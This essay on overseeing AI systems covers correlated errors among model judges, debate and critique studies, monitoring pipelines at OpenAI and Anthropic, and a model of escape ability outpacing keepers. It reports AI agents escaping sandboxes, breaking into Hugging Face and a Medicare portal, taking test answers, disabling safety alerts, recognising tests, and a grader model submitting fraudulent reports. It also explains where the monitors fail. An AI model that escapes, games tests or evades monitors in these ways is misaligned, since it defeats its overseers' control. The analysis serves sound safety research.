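A second model adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond chance. They found that the overlap grows as models become more capable, and that models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. Gorbett and Jana's largest models had only about 8 billion parameters, so the benefit they found from a different model family may shrink among stronger models.

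Later studies put numbers on the cost. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth about

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them worth about 2.2. With that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth less than 2.6, much like the ceiling that a shared blind spot imposes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of about 1,000 items, when independent judges would all have failed together on fewer than one.

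Using judges from different companies doesn't obviously help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports on three leading models from different providers, each right 91–93% of the time. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a cheaper, faster kind of judging system.

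Some of this overlap may come from the tests, because when the human label is wrong or debatable, every good judge will appear to make the same mistake. But that can't easily explain an incident in Xu's work, where two leading models checked an early version of the test and approved all 40 items. In 25 of 28 comparable pairs, the leaked value was the larger or later one, so a monitor could beat chance simply by picking the larger or later value. A simple statistical test revealed this flaw, which both models had missed and which invalidated three of Xu's findings.

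People's mistakes seem to be less correlated than models' mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, whereas correlations among human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3. This is a reason to keep people among the watchers, provided they don't simply adopt the model's opinion.

### People who come round to the model's view

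*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested 192 people on difficult questions with two possible answers, about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants could consult an AI model that they knew was right most of the time, and it answered 75% of the questions correctly. They got 55% right on their own and 71% after questioning the model, but would have scored 75% by always believing it.

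Overall accuracy can be misleading, because someone who always believes the model catches none of its errors. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than the others', but they did better on the questions the model got wrong, which are the ones a keeper cares about.

More time and outside sources didn't solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes per question researching a model's answers online. Half also received the model's suggestions on what to look up, but these didn't help. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

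Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, people may have done well by answering what they already knew and leaving the rest to the model, a strategy that stops working when the model knows everything they know.

### Debate and critique with weaker judges

Debate makes it harder for the judge to defer to a stronger model, because the judge sees an argument for each answer. Early experiments mainly found gains when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see, so the gains may only show that the quotations were useful.

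In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate obscure topics in science and technology. Across five experiments, 507 people acted as judges, and about half of them began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the share who chose the true statement from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one randomly chosen side, accuracy didn't improve. Combining several people's judgments by weighted vote did best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

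These are real gains, although 57.6% is still not far above guessing. AI judges gave mixed results. When no one tried to give them false beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance. Both started much higher than the people did, so they had less room to improve. Panels of up to seven AI judges didn't significantly improve on their initial accuracy. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer yielded to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong one, though mixing different judges reversed this.

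*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a more precise account of when an AI judge benefits. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a second copy criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with showing it only the solver's defence. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting wrong solutions it would otherwise have accepted.

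A judge much weaker than the solver could still benefit from a critic. Gemini 3 Flash gained 14 points as a judge with the critic's help, although it solved only 12.5% of the puzzles and the solver, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5%. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking after seeing the critic's claims. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could easily test both conditions before relying on a critic.

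Elasky and colleagues used a copy of the solver as the critic, but they let both argue for what they believed, so the experiment didn't test whether copies would cover for each other.

They also found that rebuttals after the first critique added nothing. Rebuttals may matter more during training, when the strong model keeps learning what the judge will accept. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies training in which one model's judgments determine another's rewards. When the judge was deliberately weakened, a critique helped it stay accurate for longer, and a rebuttal to the critique helped further. A model trained with the weakened judge, a critique and a rebuttal was nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and only a critique.

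### What made weak overseers effective

Weak overseers did best in these studies when they had something to check and a way to check it. Xu's monitors needed both a second run and a rule for comparing it with the first, and the judges that benefited from a critic were the ones that tested its claims. More capable guards usually did better in the four games, but adding judges of the same kind helped little. However, almost none of the strong models were trying to deceive anyone, and the few that were had been told to.

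The overseer's findings also have to reach someone who can use them. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) staged sales of a used car whose transmission was about to fail. The seller, an AI model, was told to hide this from the buyer, another model. A very small third model read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer when that reasoning contradicted what the seller had said. The researchers checked 60 warnings and found that 50 were correct. In one pairing, the share of buyers who walked away rose from 8% to 41%.

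The small monitor owed much of this success to reading the seller's reasoning, and nobody counted the lies it missed. When the buyer was as small as the monitor and the seller was far larger, the buyer received the warning but couldn't use it to bargain, and it still accepted a deal more often than not.

A keeper can avoid relying on the recipient's judgment by deciding in advance what a warning will do. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play a text adventure in which the most profitable choice is sometimes unethical. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each possible action on a different ethical question. The system then chose the action with the highest value of

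$$U - \lambda\Delta$$

where $U$ is how much the player wants the action, $\Delta$ is how far the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the safest option, and $\lambda$ sets how much their concern counts. After each violation $\lambda$ rises, and after each clean step it falls slightly. With a target of one violation in ten steps, it rose by 0.09 or fell by 0.01, so it held steady only when violations came at about the target rate. Violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9% of steps, and the player's reward fell only from 54 to 49.

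None of the five overseers had to understand the player's plan, but the system needed a safe option at every step and prompt reports of each violation. In this experiment, other copies of the stronger model provided those reports, so a developer who didn't trust that model would need another source for them. The method also controls only the long-run rate of violations, so Overman and Bayati consider it poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

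## AI systems in use: what their keepers have and what monitoring has caught

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools, such as a web browser.) OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, but nobody had told them to escape. The incident is therefore better evidence than most of the experiments, in which the adversaries were playing an assigned role. Several similar incidents came to light that year, and they provide an incomplete public record of how well developers contain the models they already use.

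### What a developer has that a jailer lacks

A developer can record everything a model does and search the records later to answer new questions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reviewed billions of test and training runs and found an intrusion it had missed in June, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The listeners at Farm Hall could not have done this because they reused their discs. Companies that only use agents may not have this advantage either. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) think that a bank logging every step of its agents' work would face impractical costs, and that the data would be spread across firms that don't share it.

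Unlike prison guards, a developer can also freeze a model while staff work out what is going on, or copy it and put the copy through the same situation again. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models that continually try to escape from its test environments, so that staff can find the weaknesses first. The guards at Sagan had no one like Roger Bushell working for them and reporting every tunnel. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that OpenAI can halt the output of its research models within 35 seconds of a stop command.

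Developers can even read part of a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes to produce its next word. No jailer has had anything like this, though the readings are uncertain.

### Where the developer is worse off

AI captives work fast and in large numbers. Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in, according to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. Diario TI's *OpenAI* describes how they coordinated through a message board they improvised inside a program for storing software packages. They reached Hugging Face's servers somewhat more than 30 hours after their first escape, whereas Bushell's committee needed about a year to get 76 men past a fence.

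A model may also recognise that it is being tested. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that in ten of 16 evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model's internal activity showed signs that it recognised the test more than 5% of the time. In most of the 16, its written reasoning almost never mentioned this. In an earlier study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, models took more covert actions when researchers removed such suspicions from their reasoning. Ken Allen the orangutan also behaved well in front of his keepers, but they did not use his behaviour to decide whether to let him out, whereas AI developers use test results to help decide whether to release a model.

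AI systems increasingly write their keepers' software. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), citing Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, says that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into the company's production systems. Such code could be used to hide things from the keepers, as the prisoners at Sagan hid their sand in the theatre they had built. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working on internal coding tasks had already weakened the monitoring meant to catch their misbehaviour, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026).

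Finally, the keepers' AI helpers are built much like the AI they help guard. The monitor that checks Anthropic's agents is itself a version of Claude, and models tend to make the same mistakes, whereas a guard dog shares few weaknesses with a prisoner. Helpers can misbehave too. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a case from 6 October in which a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

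### How much the developers watch

OpenAI has published the most detail about its monitoring. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* gives the coverage as of late October. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, then its flagship, the company monitors every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). It also monitors all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and most workloads of somewhat weaker models. The checks become more expensive at each stage:

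1. Probes, which are small classifiers, look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible, at the price of false alarms.
2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, looking for deception or unauthorised actions.
3. An investigating agent reads the whole history of a flagged case and can run code to examine the evidence.
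4. For sensitive workloads, a further automated step compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI doesn't yet know how well the probes detect kinds of misbehaviour it hasn't seen before. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, it therefore also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes pass. This is fairly weak protection. If the probes always miss some kind of bad act, and the reviewer recognises 80% of the cases it sees, the system has a 4% chance of catching any one such act. An agent would have to commit 17 of them, each sampled independently, before the chance of catching at least one reached a half. The most sensitive traffic, from frontier training and internal Codex use, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer, so gaps in the probes don't affect it.

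OpenAI also monitors some of its customers' agents. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, explains that the checks run after the fact and can stop a conversation. It warns that they can miss problems and advises customers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions. But when OpenAI had models review millions of user conversations, the models reported some faults that users seemed unable to perceive.

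Anthropic's August report gives one of the few public figures on human review. Roughly half of the text from the company's agent tools passes through a monitor at some point. A second automated stage then filters out false alarms and leaves about 50 agent runs a week for researchers to read. Even at an hour each, that is little more than one person's working week, so the workload is manageable. But the review depends almost entirely on the filter, and researchers can't find what it wrongly discards by reading only the runs it keeps.

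The report acknowledges that the monitoring doesn't cover all agent use and can be disabled in simple ways. Anthropic left the details out of the public version, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. A developer can apparently keep some of the secrecy that Trent Park depended on, but outsiders then can't judge how serious the weaknesses are.

Good monitors can also fail because nobody has switched them on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated its models from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The classifiers guard against dangerous users, not an escaping model, but the failure resembles the one at Wandsworth, where the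 cameras had been broken for more than a year.

Google DeepMind published a plan in June for monitoring its internal agents. The company expects that containing them will take "increasingly costly measures", as quoted by Srikumar and Nguyen.

### Reading what a model does not write down

Much of this monitoring relies on models writing out their reasoning before they act. Coffey and colleagues' small monitor caught a lying car seller by reading its reasoning. The method is getting weaker. OpenAI's own tests found a substantial decline in how much GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour, Fortune (2026) reported in September. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads only the text would miss whatever the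 model works out silently.

Developers are therefore trying to read a model's internal activity directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic built for this. Its two halves both start as copies of the model under study. The first turns a snapshot of internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, into a short description in English. The second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers match the originals, so the description has to carry information about them.

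In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The model declined to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons, without mentioning that the situation might be a test. But a tool that describes the model's internal activity produced phrases about a constructed scenario. In another trial, automated auditors with the tool did better than those without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

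The descriptions could still be wrong. The training rewards good reconstructions but doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or clear. Two copies of one model might in principle develop wording that produces good reconstructions but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings by other methods, which a production monitor can't always do while an agent is running.

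Lindsey, who wrote the update for Anthropic's interpretability team, takes a similar view. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of how a model works, but has moved much of its effort to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now they provide an extra check, which is useful even if it is mediocre, because its mistakes may differ from those of a model reading the transcript.

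### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face agents first exploited an unknown flaw in a server that held software packages, which gave them internet access. They spread through OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face, where they took the answers to the tests they were sitting. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents were running under reduced safeguards. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) says that OpenAI knew nothing about the hack until Hugging Face reported it weeks later.

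OpenAI had monitors at the time, but it wasn't running them on those tests. When it later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitoring system on, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody independent has published a check of it. OpenAI also improved the monitors knowing what had happened, so the replay is weaker evidence that they would catch a new kind of incident.

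The monitors have since had at least one real success. On 20 September, a model in training used a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses to get online. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person was looking at the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days while it repaired the containment.

The Medicare case went much more slowly. On 19 June an OpenAI agent with a research task about medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It took non-public data but no patient records. OpenAI had logged the intrusion by 12 August, 54 days later. It told the agency on 10 September by emailing an address for tips from the public, and staff took almost 36 hours to notice the message. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine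 days after the email.

IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". Australia's security agencies had not detected the breach, and KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that an inquiry would look into why.

The table compares these with other cases from 2026.

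| What happened | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| A Meta agent exposed company and user data (March) | Not stated | 2 hours |
| OpenAI agents made over 15,000 edits to a German coding wiki (from mid-May) | Outside researchers published it, but OpenAI already knew | Not known |
| An OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal (19 June) | OpenAI, reviewing old records | Up to 54 days |
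| An OpenAI model spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet (26 June) | OpenAI | Over two months |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face (July) | Hugging Face | Weeks |
| An OpenAI model in training got online (20 September) | OpenAI's monitors | 15 minutes |

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases. Forlini reports that most dated from May or June and that the company discovered or disclosed them only months later. In one, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The question of whether this was ethical had come up repeatedly in its written reasoning. The model that graded its answers marked some correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the behaviour.

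A grader that misses cheating can do more harm than a prison guard who misses a smuggled parcel, because the grader also rewards the cheating. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, points out that this reward makes such cheating more likely next time.

People disagree about what went wrong in these cases. Many AI safety researchers blame a failure to give the models the right aims, and expect the problem to get worse as agents learn to reason covertly. Many security professionals blame companies for skipping basic precautions. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view* takes a middle position, arguing that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face incident but that more capable agents will need new ones. The known facts fit this view quite well. Tighter containment would have stopped the July escape, and a monitor that OpenAI already had might have caught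 it. By September the containment was better, but a model still found a hole in it.

OpenAI has since cut training off from the live internet and extended its monitoring. Mint's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, called the company's earlier round of safeguards "by no means sufficient" because the models are improving so fast.

### How many cases are missing

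The published list includes only cases that somebody caught, so it can't show how many the monitors missed. Nineteen published cases could mean twenty real ones or two thousand. The list also omits at least one case OpenAI knew about, the German wiki, which the company left out because it resembled cases it had already described, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, speaks of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A plaintiff has reason to count generously, but 80 is far more than nineteen.

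English prisons must report every escape under a fixed definition, whereas AI developers mostly decide what to publish. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed by then would not have covered these events. OpenAI may therefore look worse than competitors that have published less. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* notes that Anthropic's models also hacked into three organisations during testing.

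The delays in detection are more informative than the number of cases. Some intrusions in the early summer went unnoticed for weeks or months, which shows that the keepers' attention was elsewhere, whatever the monitors could have done. The 15-minute delay in September shows that the new system can work quickly on an escape it recognises, but one such success is little evidence that it would catch a model that gets out more quietly.

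A developer could estimate how many bad acts its monitors miss by searching the same records twice with unrelated methods. Suppose the monitors find 40 bad acts, a separate team finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The monitors caught 20 of the team's 30, or two thirds. If they caught the same share of all bad acts, there were about 60, and about 10 were missed by both searches. If the two searches tend to miss the same acts, the true number is higher, so the second search should work as differently from the first as possible.

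According to РБК-Україна's *ШІ може зламати систему зсередини*, outside analysts from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's defences and found some weaknesses. Apollo Research is due to assess whether the company's safeguards would detect a model secretly working against its developers.

OpenAI said in September that the industry had not solved alignment (getting models to act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Martin reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for a slowdown, while other AI executives see no need for one. In November OpenAI wrote that it holds back models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and that its new requirements slow its releases. But models that haven't been released can still get into outside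 systems. The model that did most to drive the Hugging Face break-in was for internal use only, as was the agent that got into the Medicare portal.

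## Whether amplification can grow as fast as the captive's ability

English prisons had thirty years to reduce escapes, and their prisoners became no more capable in that time. An AI developer has much less time. The monitors that flagged an escape within 15 minutes in September 2026 will soon be watching more capable models, so how long they stay good enough depends on how fast the monitors and the models improve.

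### An illustrative race

Suppose a captive gains 200 Elo points a year at escaping, and each doubling of the keeper's resources adds 50 points to the keeper's rating as a guard. Nobody has measured either number for a real AI system, so they only illustrate how the pieces fit together. If the keeper's resources grow by a factor of $g$ a year, the gap grows each year by

$$200 - 50\log_2 g$$

Each doubling of the keeper's resources takes twice as much as the last and adds the same 50 points. The captive gains 200 points a year, so the keeper has to double its resources four times a year, a sixteenfold increase, to hold the gap steady. After two years it would need 256 times what it started with. If its resources grow 4.6-fold a year instead, they double about 2.2 times, which adds 110 points, and the gap widens by 90 points a year. A keeper that starts 400 points ahead stops ten attempts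 in eleven. At that rate it would stop 78% of them after two years and only half after about four and a half.

Better helpers could stop a keeper from falling further behind more cheaply than a bigger budget could. A developer can replace its monitor with a better model each year without spending more to run it. If that adds 90 points a year, less than half of what the captive gains, the gap stops growing.

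A restriction narrows the gap only once. If the gap grows by 90 points a year, a restriction worth 400 points would offset about four and a half years of growth, provided the captive doesn't adapt to it. The chess engine Leela did adapt to playing without a knight, after volunteers trained it to. A developer relying on restriction alone would have to remove another 90 points' worth of moves every year from a system it built to be useful.

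The keeper can also recover lost ground if the task has a ceiling. Suppose extra ability stops helping the captive once it is 400 points better than it is today. It gets there in two years, by which time the gap has grown by 180 points. The keeper, still gaining 110 a year, makes up the full 400 points after about 3.6 years, and the gap returns to its original size. Until then the gap is wider than it was at the start, and the captive may need only one escape.

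### What the measured rates say about each side

The example's figure of 4.6 comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Its collection of short analyses, *Data Insights*, reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At the lower rate, the keeper in the example would gain 69 points a year instead of 110. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months.

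However, the same capacity also runs the captives. If the agents' work grows as fast as capacity, and the developer keeps spending the same share on monitoring, each action gets no more checking than before. The developer could raise that share, but not for long. If it starts by spending 1% as much on monitoring as on the work itself, and the checking needed per action grows sixteenfold each year, it will be spending equal amounts on the two after about 20 months.

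The amount of work to review seems to be growing very fast in the places where a rogue model could do the most harm. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That rate can't last, since it would multiply usage by 4,096 in a year, but even three months of it would multiply usage by eight. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If the same people spent the same hours reviewing that code, each line would get an eighth of the review time.

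There is no published measure of the captive's skill at escaping, so the best available figures are for general ability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change coming in April 2024. METR, the AI safety organisation, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. Growth in task length sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten the doubling time from seven months to five.

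Those data stop in late 2025, and progress has probably sped up again at one company at least. METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Its main result, quoted in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and thinks that most of the acceleration came from AI assistance. In the illustrative race, a factor of 1.9 would raise the captive's gain from 200 points a year to 380, and the gap would widen by 270 points a year instead of 90.

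The size of the speed-up is much less certain than its existence. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and getting past a guard isn't obviously that kind of task. As METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the conclusion.

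### How far the monitors lag

A keeper who depends on helper models also has to know how far those helpers trail the models they monitor. Developers rarely publish this, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer a rough guide. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are about as good at hacking as the best closed models were six or seven months earlier.

Suppose a trusted monitor has a similar lag. If models gain 200 points a year, a lag of six and a half months puts the monitor about 108 points behind, and it would win 35% of the time in a contest that favours neither side. If progress speeds up to 380 points a year, the gap grows to 206 points and the monitor would win 23% of the time, even if the developer keeps replacing it on schedule.

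Whether the lag stays constant depends on why the developer trusts the monitor. If the developer trusts it because it is too weak to plot against anyone, the limit on the monitor's ability stays fixed as captives improve. Carlsmith's example of a model weak enough to trust was GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and a developer that still relied on it would add a year to the lag every year. If the developer instead trusts models that pass thorough testing, it can switch to a better monitor whenever one passes. Keeping up therefore seems to require trust based on testing, which is harder to justify.

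### Which kinds of help can grow

Keepers can buy more computing, and once they have a helper model they can easily run many copies of it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* gives reasons to expect small, cheap models to match today's frontier quickly, so a monitor as good as this year's best model should soon cost much less to run. But Epoch also thinks a shortage of computing is likely soon, especially for the long records that agents work through. A monitor that reads an agent's whole history has to process the same records, so thorough monitoring may become more expensive even as quick checks become cheaper.

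Automated checks also scale well. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems in the autumn of 2026, and Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the company's models did much of the finding. The number doesn't show how many issues remain, but people alone would probably have found far fewer in that time.

Formal proof may keep up with the captive's ability better than any other kind of amplification. A program that checks proofs applies the same simple rules to every line, so its work depends on the length of the proof and not on how clever the author was. It would still reject a false step from a captive a thousand points better at mathematics than its keepers. But the checker can only confirm properties that someone has stated exactly, and a developer can state "this program never writes to that disk" far more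 easily than "this program does nothing we would regret". People also have to make sure that the stated property is the one that matters.

Expert attention grows slowly. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building more capable models to alignment, security and safeguards, and Parekh writes that over 100 more are now moving, including some of its most senior people. This is a large step for one company but would be hard to repeat. Sixteenfold annual growth would turn 100 people into 1,600 after a year and 25,600 after two, and there may not be that many people in the world who can do the work. Each extra person may also add less as the models improve, as happened in freestyle chess.

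People don't react faster as agents become more capable. In September, a person was looking at the alert three minutes after OpenAI's monitors raised it. If the next generation of agents works ten times as fast, they will take ten times as many actions in those three minutes. The developer can let the monitor stop an agent without waiting for a person, and OpenAI's monitoring of its customers' agents can already end a conversation. But false alarms will then interrupt useful work before anyone has reviewed them.

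Secrecy gets harder to maintain as the keeper's side grows. If each person who knows how the monitoring works has a 1% chance of letting it slip in a given year, a team of ten has a 90% chance of keeping the secret that year, while a team of 100 has a 37% chance. The real chance per person is unknown and may be much lower, but Trent Park would have been harder to keep secret with ten times the staff.

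### Letting each model guard the next

The hopeful answer is that keepers can also use the improvements that make the captive more able. Once a developer has vetted a new model, it can use that model to monitor the next one, so the monitors would improve as fast as the captives, one generation behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI systems that people direct well to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. The oversight games give the hopeful answer some support, since guards gained more from general ability than their adversaries did in three of the four games.

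Keepers should also get some of the help from AI that builders get. Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model told METR in informal polls and interviews that they were about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. Their models were improving only about twice as fast as before, so either they were overestimating or much of what limits progress is work that AI doesn't speed up. Still, if AI can help builders train a model faster, it can presumably help keepers test that model faster.

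The weak point is vetting the monitors. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), a November update from METR, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits of frontier developers, says she thinks it is becoming harder to understand why models do what they do. If the tests get worse while the models get better, keepers will be less able to detect what each new monitor could be hiding.

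Developers also have to vet more often. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, a pace of about nine a year. As another illustration, if each new model has a 5% chance of being untrustworthy and passing its tests anyway, the chance that at least one of nine gets through is 37%.

A bad model that passes vetting goes on to help vet its successor and may approve another bad one, so a single failure can spoil every later generation. A 5% failure rate is therefore more serious here than in most industries, where it would mean that 5% of the products are bad. Nested oversight has the same weakness, because every level has to work. A developer can limit the damage by having several earlier models vet each new one, including old ones that people understand well. That would work if the old models could still recognise the problem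 and didn't share the newer model's errors.

So optimists are right that helper models can keep pace with the captive's ability, but it is unclear whether anyone can keep confirming that those models are on the keeper's side. That work still falls largely on people, who are the keeper's scarcest resource.

### Slowing the captive down

If the keeper can't improve fast enough, developers could slow the captive's growth instead. In the illustrative race, a keeper who gains 110 points a year could hold the gap steady if developers spread each year of the captive's progress over 22 months.

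Slowing the captives' development would help keepers less if their helpers are AI models too, because the same research produces both, so the helpers' progress would also slow. Slowing down helps most with work that needs calendar time, such as testing a model, repairing containment, and training people to audit. Money and computing do least to speed up this work.

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone down together don't exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports 1,224 signatures and stresses that the request was to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one.

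In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that developers must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. On 30 November he outlined possible legislation, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. The outline also included risk assessments, compulsory testing with a government power to block training, outside evaluators inside companies, and capability thresholds that a model may cross only with matching gains in safety.

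Waiting 60 to 90 days before each model helps build its successor limits the chain to at most four to six steps a year instead of nine. If the risk per model stays at 5%, the chance that a bad model gets through in a year falls from 37% to between 19% and 26%. The developer also has longer to test each model, which should lower the 5% risk.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. The wait applies only to research meant to make future models more capable, so its safety and security staff can use the new model from the first day, according to Parekh. This is sensible because it gives the keepers a short head start with each new model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and may extend the delay if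 its safety work isn't far enough along.

Many people who share Amodei's worry think this is far too little. The Swedish researcher Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop the car rather than slow down a little. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once AI is improving itself. The voluntary proposal's 14-day waits would then total 84 days, while the legal proposal's waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to work on alignment. By that standard, only the legal proposal might provide enough time.

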